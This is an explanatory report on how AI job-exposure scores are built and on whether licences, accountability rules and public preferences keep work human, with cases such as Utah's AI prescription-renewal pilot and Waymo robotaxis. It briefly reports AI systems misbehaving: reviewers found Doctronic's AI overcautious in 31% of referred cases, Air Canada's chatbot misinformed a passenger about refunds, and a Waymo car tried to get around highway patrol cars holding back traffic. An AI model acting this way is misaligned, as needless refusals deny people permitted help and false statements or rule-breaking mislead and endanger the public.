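Compared with the 2023 scores, the calibrated index fell most for physical jobs and jobs that centre on dealing with people in real time. Court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes can't all be attributed to the context, because the rubric and the models had also changed since 2023.

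Individual tasks show the change more clearly. In 2023, GPT-4 rated a chatbot as able to halve the time a phlebotomist takes to explain a blood test to a patient. The task's new score is 0 because the phlebotomist still has to explain the test in person. Lawyers' presentations to judges and juries also score 0, while writing their briefs scores 1.

Labelling tasks by time gives a lot of weight to personal contact and very little to accountability. A lawyer may spend all morning in court and one minute signing a brief. The rubric rules out tasks whose main constraint is an official sign-off in person, but signing rarely takes up most of a task. The court reporter's 0.21 therefore probably reflects hours spent in the courtroom and has little to do with the rule that a human must certify the transcript. In Gao and Huang's Tech-Risk model, by contrast, a risky final decision can reduce the whole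 task's score to 0 however little time it takes.

People also use AI for some tasks that score near zero. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 24% score 0.25 or less in the calibrated index and 12% do in the uncalibrated one. One example is critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. People can find Claude useful for a task even if it doesn't halve the time the task takes.

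### Credit for software nobody has built

Tasks that need additional software or image tools get half a point by convention. If δ is the credit for such tasks, the letting agent from the first example scores

0.25 + 0.35 × δ

because writing takes 25% of the week, and document checks and leases take 35%. The score is 0.25 with no credit, 0.425 with half credit and 0.60 with full credit. Once δ passes about 0.71, every letting agent in the country joins the highly exposed group.

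The table shows how many million workers are in occupations above 0.5 at each level of credit.

| Credit (δ) | 2023 scores | Context, not calibrated | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated count rises from 8.6 million to 45.0 million workers, or from about 7% to 34%, even though the models' assessments of the tasks don't change. If all the other workers were counted as protected, their share would fall from about 93% to 66%.

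Whether exposure looks higher or lower than in 2023 also depends on how much credit the index gives tasks that need more tools. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in that class, while the new models, given the context, put 12% to 24% there. At half credit, the calibrated index therefore has fewer highly exposed workers than the 2023 scores, but at a quarter or no credit it has more.

Giving low credit to tasks that need added software suits a description of work today. Full credit, which OpenAI's framework gives, makes more sense for someone planning ten years ahead who expects developers to build the tools. Mouchel and colleagues say that no evidence can settle the choice, but that seems too strong for a forecast, because researchers can later check which of the imagined tools appeared. The new ratings already offer some evidence. Of the tasks that GPT-4 thought would need more software, the calibrated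 index rates 18% as within reach of a standard AI agent and 41% as out of reach even with added software.

Some findings depend less on the index's design than the counts do. At every level of credit, both versions with context match Claude use across occupations more closely than the 2023 scores do. All four new versions also separate physical tasks from other tasks better than GPT-4 did, although part of that advantage comes from their finer scale. At half credit, the best-paid fifth of workers is more exposed than the worst-paid fifth in every version. The ranking of occupations is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the calibrated index and the 2023 scores at half credit or more, but the correlation drops to 0.54 if tools that don't exist yet get no credit. Ranking paralegals as more exposed than paediatricians is therefore safer than estimating how many million workers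 are exposed.

### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

Counting actual use might seem to avoid these judgements. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which combines the 2023 scores with records of Claude use from August and November 2025. A task scores 0 unless it meets two conditions:

1. The data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it. This threshold protects users' privacy and keeps a few misclassified conversations from counting.
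2. It passes the filter of a 2023 score of at least 0.5.

A task that meets both gets

task score = ½ + ½ × automated share

The automated share is the proportion of uses in which Claude did the task rather than just helping someone do it. Use through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies build into their own software, counts as fully automated. The index gives automated uses extra weight because automation is more likely than assistance to affect jobs. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by time.

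With invented usage figures, the letting agent's score works out as follows.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 score | Uses | Automated share | Task score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write listings and letters | 25% | 1 | 800 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Check payslips and identity papers | 15% | 0.5 | 80 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the tenant and sign the lease | 20% | 0.5 | 150 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.100 |
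| Show flats to visitors | 30% | 0 | 500 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Fit locks and test alarms | 10% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | | | 0.288 |

The document checks score 0 because they are 20 uses below the minimum. Showing flats has 500 uses but scores 0 because the 2023 filter excludes it. The filter also excludes about 44% of the occupation-task pairs that Mouchel and colleagues could compare.

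The filter discards little of Claude's overall use, since 97% of it is for tasks that GPT-4 rated as feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory can cite this to defend the filter, but most of that use comes from office work, so the figure is weak evidence about waiters or carpenters. They acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step" and report that the ranking of jobs barely changes under many alternatives. They also suggest updating the 2023 scores.

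### Why three in ten workers score zero

About 30% of US workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of 0, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that these workers' tasks appeared too rarely in the data to reach the threshold. They use this group as the unexposed comparison when they look for effects on employment, which is reasonable if they only need workers for whose tasks people have rarely used Claude so far.

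The zeros depend partly on who uses Claude, so they don't show that the 30% is protected. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that food preparation workers make up 8.8% of US employment but only 0.7% of Claude conversations. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of employment, 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use. A programmer's task therefore passes 100 uses much more easily than a cook's, and giving business use full weight probably widens the gap. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure and adjusted it for the mix of users, its association with official projections of job growth shrank by 45%.

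Surveys find some AI use even in jobs of this kind. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and 11% of fast-food and counter workers and 14% of janitors said they used generative AI for their jobs. They also found that software often assigns conversations to the wrong task because it has no information on the user's occupation. For example, it classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A letting agent's request for help with a letter may therefore be counted towards the exposure of editors instead of letting agents.

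A chatbot's records also would not show every way of losing a job. For example, a restaurant might install ordering screens and dismiss cashiers who had never used Claude.

The gap between theoretical and observed exposure may partly reflect human requirements, but it doesn't measure them. Claude usage records show no one authorising drug refills, for instance, although GPT-4 rated that task as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints and human checks among the possible reasons for such gaps. But in computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 scores rate 94% of tasks as exposed, while Claude covers only 33%. Few of those jobs need a licence or depend on personal contact, so slow adoption and missing software must explain much of the difference.

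### One score for every workplace

All these indices give each occupation a single score, even though people in the same occupation can do different work. Suppose half of all letting agents write listings in an office and would score 0.8, while the other half show flats and would score 0.05. The average is 0.425, so an index would count no letting agents as highly exposed, even though half of them are.

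Jobs within an occupation seem to vary this much. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important in their occupation, and the average worker reported regularly doing only 4.7 of them. The lists clearly don't describe everyone's work, though some people may have reported too few activities. AI use also varies within occupations, and in about 40% of them, between a fifth and a half of workers use generative AI. Human requirements may vary too, since one state may require a licence that its neighbour doesn't, and some agencies' clients may insist on meeting the agent.

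In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) uses O*NET's average ratings of working conditions and accepts that an average can't describe every workplace. The ratings allow comparisons across hundreds of occupations, which no one could study one workplace at a time. If the scores are right on average, the total number of exposed hours is right too, however unevenly those hours are spread among workers. But averaging distorts counts of workers above a cut-off, which are the figures people quote most often.

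### Whether raters repeat received opinion

These scores increasingly rely on judgements generated by language models. A model trained on many articles that call the human touch irreplaceable may rate nursing as safe from automation for that reason alone. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes researchers who call the method "circular", because the technology being studied is also the measuring tool.

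Mouchel's team added the context partly to deal with this problem. They argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that a score should rest on more than a model's assertions. But the context is only a partial solution. The news articles come largely from business and technology outlets, which cover office software much better than physical work. The rubric also tells the models to rule out work that depends on in-person interaction "that cannot be substituted", so the scores are unlikely to reflect any willingness among patients to accept a machine.

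Exposure scores also vary widely with the model that does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%. The Financial Times column *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10% exposed when rated by GPT-4, just over 50% when rated by GPT-5 and 80% when rated by Claude. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that the models disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Human requirements are likely to matter in those jobs.

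The spread suggests that the models' scores don't all reflect a single opinion, though the models could still share a bias. The models also differ more in how high they score tasks than in how they rank them. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared two Claude models on 3,666 tasks and found a correlation of 0.76, with one model scoring 8.6 points higher on average. A constant difference like that doesn't affect comparisons between occupations, but it can push millions of workers over a cut-off.

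Human experts aren't obviously better, as the outdated 2013 assumptions about creative work show. Models are cheap enough to run several times, and Yin, in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, recommends publishing the range of results instead of a single number. But researchers can't tell which rating in a range is right without outcomes to compare the ratings with, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* says those don't exist yet.

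### Work as people do it now

O*NET describes how people currently do a job, which may not be how the job has to be done. The letting agent spends 30% of the week showing flats because that is how agencies let flats. An owner could instead post a video tour and give visitors a door code. If tenants accepted that, showing flats would not require an agent's physical work or personal contact.

The ratings by Mouchel and colleagues include, for example, the telephone operator's task of watching the signal lights on a switchboard and pressing buttons to connect calls. GPT-4 rated this task as exposed in 2023, but it scores 0 in the new index, presumably because it requires hands. Yet automatic exchanges replaced most switchboard operators long ago without using robots to press the buttons.

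The same problem could affect the court reporter's score. Sitting through a hearing takes hours, so a measure based on time counts it as most of the job. A court that records its hearings could do without the reporter in the room, and only the certification rule would still require a person. Lund and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed list of tasks can't capture how AI may reorganise work or create new kinds of it. New tasks may need people, so the error doesn't always overstate how protected a job is.

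Still, there are good reasons to start from current practice. Researchers can observe it, whereas in SHRM's surveys workers' answers become unsteady when they have to imagine a technology that doesn't exist. Current practice is also some evidence of what customers want, since somebody is paying for the agent's visits. O*NET also changes over time, and Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks. But a full round of the Department of Labor's surveys takes more than four years, and O*NET can only include a new way of working after people have adopted it.

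## Does accountability require a human worker?

Whether the certificate on a court transcript keeps any court reporters employed depends on why the court wants it. Discussions of accountability often merge three separate reasons for having a person:

- *A legal rule*: a statute, regulation or licence condition says that a human, usually a licence holder, must do or approve something.
- *Liability*: somebody has to pay if the work causes harm.
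- *Answerability*: people want someone who can explain a decision and take the blame if it was wrong.

A letting agent's signature on a lease may involve three kinds of accountability. The law may let only licensed agents sign, the owner may want compensation if the tenant turns out to be a fraud, and a rejected applicant may want a person to explain the decision. Only the legal rule necessarily requires a licensed human. A company or its insurer can pay the compensation, and a manager who handles no leases could explain the decision.

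Richmond's category of "regulatory and accountability necessity" covers all of this. Gao and Huang also give tasks lower scores for the risk of a lawsuit, although a customer can usually sue a firm whether a machine or an employee made the mistake.

### What a licence reserves

In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence from a government agency that gave them legal authority to work in an occupation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

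| Occupations | Share of workers with a licence |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 16.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

Some of these people hold a licence that their job doesn't require. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credentials*, 19.1% of US jobs require one. The Bureau dates that figure to 2023, but an earlier edition gives the same figure for 2021, so it may be older than stated. The share is lower than the 26% of jobs in which SHRM's respondents reported a legal barrier, and close to the 19.6% of labour time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify as restricted.

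Even the lower figure overstates the protection, because a licensing rule usually limits which people may do the work without requiring that a person do it. More than 99.5% of city and intercity bus drivers need a licence. Taxi drivers need one too, but California also issues permits to companies whose cars have no driver.

Licensing requirements also vary by task and occupation. A US lawyer needs a licence to advise clients and appear in court, but a paralegal without one can search the documents and draft the brief. Among plumbers, 38.3% need a licence for their jobs, compared with 35.8% of electricians and 99.5% of hairdressers. Nobody in the debate seems to think hairdressing is much safer from automation than plumbing, as it would be if licensing were what prevented automation.

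### Court reporters and airline pilots

Federal law lets US district courts record a hearing in shorthand, by machine or as an electronic sound recording, but a person has to certify the transcript. That person can be the reporter or someone else the court has designated to produce the record. For depositions, where witnesses testify before trial, the federal rules require an officer to administer the oath and certify the record, but lawyers may choose audio or video instead of stenography.

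These rules require a human only for the oath and the certificate, which take minutes, and not for the hours of stenography. Alaska's courts have relied on audio recordings for more than sixty years. California's statute is stricter and has long limited electronic recording to minor cases. But in September 2024 the Los Angeles Superior Court, because it was short of reporters, allowed recording in some family, probate and civil hearings where the statute doesn't authorise it.

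US regulations require at least two pilots on every scheduled airline flight, so the number of pilots rises with the number of flights, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. This is a stronger rule than requiring a person to certify transcripts, since one person can sign any number of them.

The second pilot isn't needed for accountability, however, because the captain already commands the flight and answers for it. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study of a proposal to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. It concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current practice. Its concerns included fatigue, a pilot suddenly falling ill and having no colleague to cross-check decisions. These are all safety problems that better cockpits might solve.

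Crew rules have changed for that reason before. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as a third member of the cockpit crew. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new generation of jets was safe with two pilots, and the engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't allow AI to do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

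A patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common medicines for up to 90 days, but it can't change a dose, start a new treatment or handle controlled drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, reduces human review in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. They check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reach the pharmacy, and from then on they check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first phase by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250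 prescriptions separately.

Every prescription carries a physician's name in every phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the physician approves each one, either directly or through a protocol set for the AI, and that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a provider who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In the final phase, the law would still require the physician's name, but the physician wouldn't have to read most of the prescriptions and would face little professional risk from them.

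Patients keep every right to sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out how to divide liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Early results are encouraging but limited. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either that physician or a second one agreed with 97%. So about two in every 100 requests led to a renewal recommendation that neither physician supported. Physicians would stop those renewals if they reviewed every recommendation, but they would miss most of them if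 they reviewed only a 5–10% sample, leaving the pharmacist as the last check.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. They also found the AI overcautious in 31% of the clinical cases it referred to them. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Seven months in, physicians were still approving every renewal, so these results don't show how the system performs alone.

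In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) noted that a physician still reviewed each refill. In October the state approved three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

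Nolla Health's acne system examines a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight treatments applied to the skin. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that doctors will review the first 100 prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

All of these permissions are temporary. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office can extend a pilot or end it at any time. Utah has shown that a state can suspend a rule quickly, but it hasn't repealed any.

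### Therapy in Illinois and oversight in the European Union

Illinois, by contrast, bars companies from offering therapy through AI under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

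The Act protects far more of a job than Utah's rule does. Talking with clients takes up most of a therapist's working time, and the Act reserves all of it for a person, so a therapist can't sign off on a hundred AI conversations a day. But the Act covers services offered as therapy, so it does little about people who take their problems to a general chatbot. If enough people do that, therapists could lose clients even with the law in force.

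The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, but does not require a person to do the work itself. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

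The Act rarely specifies how many people must oversee a system. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An employer could assign one person to a system that ranks 50 applicants or 50,000, as long as that person can oversee it effectively.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

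### Waymo and the missing driver

Waymo's robotaxis do a licensed job without a human driver. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Remote staff give guidance when a car's software can't clearly determine what to do, but no individual is responsible for a ride the way a taxi driver is.

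When a car has no human driver, the company answers for it. California requires firms to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they put driverless cars on the road. Insurers can price that risk because crashes are easy to count. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found two injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have produced.

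Traffic law took longer to adjust. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to fine. Since July 2026 officers in the state have been able to send a notice to the company.

Regulators can also punish a company more heavily than they can punish any driver. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The ban covered every car Waymo runs in the state, while a human driver who did the same might have lost one licence. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, and California didn't ask Waymo to put drivers back in them.

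Other kinds of work may be harder to insure. A crash is obvious immediately, but bad legal advice or a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed for years, and one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of clients at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

In 2018, however, the Food and Drug Administration authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. No clinician has to interpret the images, and the manufacturer carries malpractice insurance for the system's results.

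### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

Radiology looks like the opposite case, since hospitals keep hiring radiologists despite good software. In *The algorithm will see you now*, Mousa (2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

Accountability is part of the explanation. Federal rules allow only a qualified physician to interpret a mammogram, and regulators have cleared most radiology software as an aid to a doctor. But Mousa gives several other reasons. Most programs look for only one or a few conditions and often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. When scans get faster and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them.

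A Swedish trial suggests that loosening the rules on review can reduce radiologists' work. Breast screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) describe the trial of more than 100,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. AI scored the scans of half the women for risk. Most of these scans then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two. This cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

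A radiologist still looked at every image, so a study of only whether the work needs a person would have shown no change. So far, though, growing demand for scans has probably supported radiologists' jobs more than the rule about who interprets the images has.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Rules that keep a person in the process usually assume that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Elish (2019) gives a reason to doubt this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

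One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish argues that the automation helped create the conditions for their mistakes.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also fits the idea. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit the pedestrian, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the employee had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety management. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years'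 probation. The employee was plainly careless, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that seldom needs help.

Experiments show that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

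Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Giving them the patient's clinical history did help. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct how they used the predictions, it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

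Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the better performer and to worsen them when the AI was. The case for rules requiring human review therefore gets weaker as the software improves. But an average hides rare disasters, and a reviewer who slightly lowers everyday accuracy might still be worth having if they stop one catastrophic mistake.

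Human reviewers may not have time to read the cases they review. Many US states require health insurers to involve a doctor before refusing a claim on medical grounds. ProPublica (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care.

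### Does somebody need real control?

One response to this evidence is to insist that the accountable person has the time, information and authority to reject what the machine proposes. Without these, a signature mainly shows whom to blame, a danger that McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) call "liability laundering" in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. They think professionals such as lawyers and doctors can charge more because they bear the risk of their own judgement. They also accept that the law, rather than economics, keeps this work human.

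Compensation may also not satisfy people who want someone to blame. Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* that people look for a guilty party after a serious harm, but that a machine can't deserve punishment and its makers may not be to blame. The company can be fined but not imprisoned. This objection is most convincing for decisions such as sentencing a defendant or refusing someone's asylum claim, where the public may insist that an identifiable person decide.

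The accountable person does not necessarily have to work on each case. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and their responsibility for it. An engineer or a senior manager could meet the second condition for a whole fleet of self-driving cars.

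Supporters of institutional accountability add that organisations already answer for work that no single employee controls. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and did not need to find an employee at fault.

An EU directive requires member countries to extend strict product liability to software, including AI, by 9 December 2026. An injured person will then have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a landlord whose software chose a tenant who never paid rent.

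A company can also go bankrupt before it pays its victims, which is why insurance matters so much to this argument. And organisations have to prevent harm as well as pay for it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, and to show by experiment that any proposed human oversight works.

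The choice between these approaches could greatly affect employment. Suppose a renewal service like Doctronic's handled 10,000 prescriptions a month and a proper check took two minutes. Checking every prescription would take about 333 hours a month, the work of two full-time physicians. Checking a sample of 5–10% would take 17 to 33 hours. If the company only had to answer for the results, the law might not require any physician hours, although the insurer might still insist on some.

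## Do people insist on dealing with a person?

A patient may want to see a physician even where no law requires it. If enough patients do, and someone pays for the visits, this preference could protect more jobs than a rule requiring a physician's signature, because a visit takes far longer than signing.

Whether a machine could replace a physician depends largely on what the patient wants. The patient may want *social skill*, such as explaining a diagnosis clearly or noticing that someone is frightened. A machine that did these things well enough would be a substitute. Or the patient may value a *social role*, which only a person can fill, however well a machine performs. Chess players fill such a role, because fans want to watch people play even though a phone could beat them.

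Someone who phoned a bank to change an address would probably not mind learning afterwards that a machine had taken the call, but a person who had confessed their sins to a machine they took for a priest would feel cheated, even if a priest would have used exactly the same words. McGurk and Khachaturov use the term *relational presence labour* for work whose value lies in another person's decision to pay attention. They think the idea applies best to therapy, care and teaching, and less well to companionship, because some people already form emotional bonds with chatbots.

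### Why jobs with social skill grew

David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) is the best-known evidence that computers have not displaced work with people. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of the US labour force in jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points. The share in jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points.

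Deming's explanation is a model in which people with better social skills lose less time coordinating with colleagues, so a team can give each member the work that person does best. Computers were bad at this kind of interaction, which made people who were good at it more valuable.

The growth therefore shows that social skill paid well when machines had little of it, not that customers insisted on a person. Deming's data end ten years before ChatGPT, and if software can now hold a useful conversation, the trend is a poor guide to the next thirty years.

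### What Americans think should stay human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of resistance in *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), a survey of 2,357 US adults with quotas to match the census. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each person saw the O*NET titles and descriptions of ten occupations drawn at random from a list of 940. For each occupation, they said whether AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take those tasks over. They answered once for AI as it was at the time and once for an imagined AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost.

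With the AI of 2025, a majority supported automation in 30% of the occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, the figure rose to 58%, a gain of about 266 of the 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* concludes that most resistance depends on what people think AI can do. Because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, it's impossible to tell from the answers whether quality or price changed people's minds.

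To find objections that better AI wouldn't remove, Friis and Riley used a seven-item scale of *moral repugnance*, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong in itself. One item reads "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another is about whether the respondent would feel betrayed to discover that AI was used in the job. Each respondent's score for an occupation is the average of their seven answers, from 1 to 7, and the occupation's score is the average across everyone who rated it. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the occupations with the highest and lowest scores.

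| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

An occupation counts as repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average lies above 4, the middle of the scale. About 12% of occupations, some 113 of the 940, meet that condition. The list seems to reflect social roles more than social skills. It includes athletes and judges, who don't need to be unusually good with people, but not search marketing strategists, who may well be.

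Like the shares in OpenAI's European study, the 12% is a share of occupations rather than workers. The share of employment could be well above or below 12%, depending on which large occupations are on the list.

In about 58% of occupations, a majority supported automation if the AI was better and cheaper, and only 12% of occupations count as repugnant to automate. At least 30% therefore fall into neither group. For these occupations, respondents may have been thinking of the workers' incomes, or may have doubted that such an AI was possible. The largest uncertainty in the results, which the headline figures don't show, is whether these occupations will keep their human workers.

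### How much weight the survey can bear

Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the confidence intervals are wide. If an occupation's scores had a standard deviation of 1.8, for example, its average would have to exceed about 4.7 for the whole interval to lie above 4. A larger survey would probably have classified more occupations as repugnant and more as acceptable.

An average above the midpoint also doesn't mean that everyone agreed. Even the clergy's average of 5.91 could include a good number of people who wouldn't mind AI, although the Harvard institute describes it as facing "complete rejection" in these occupations.

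The scale also relies on people to predict how they would react to a technology they haven't encountered. Moral objections to a trade sometimes last, as they have with organ sales, and sometimes fade, as they did with life insurance. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought it improper to insure a life because it put a price on a death.

A more basic limit is that respondents were judging jobs for the whole country, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone who never goes to church can object to a robot priest. Such opinions may predict laws better than purchases. Illinois, for example, already allows only people to provide therapy. But where there is no such law, therapists need clients who will choose a person even when a cheaper AI service is available.

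People also accept AI for some tasks and not others, which a question about a whole occupation can't capture. Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications staff decide task by task. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of using AI about 45 everyday uses of AI agents. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than anything to do with mental or physical health. Many were happy for AI to do most of a task as long as a person had the final say.

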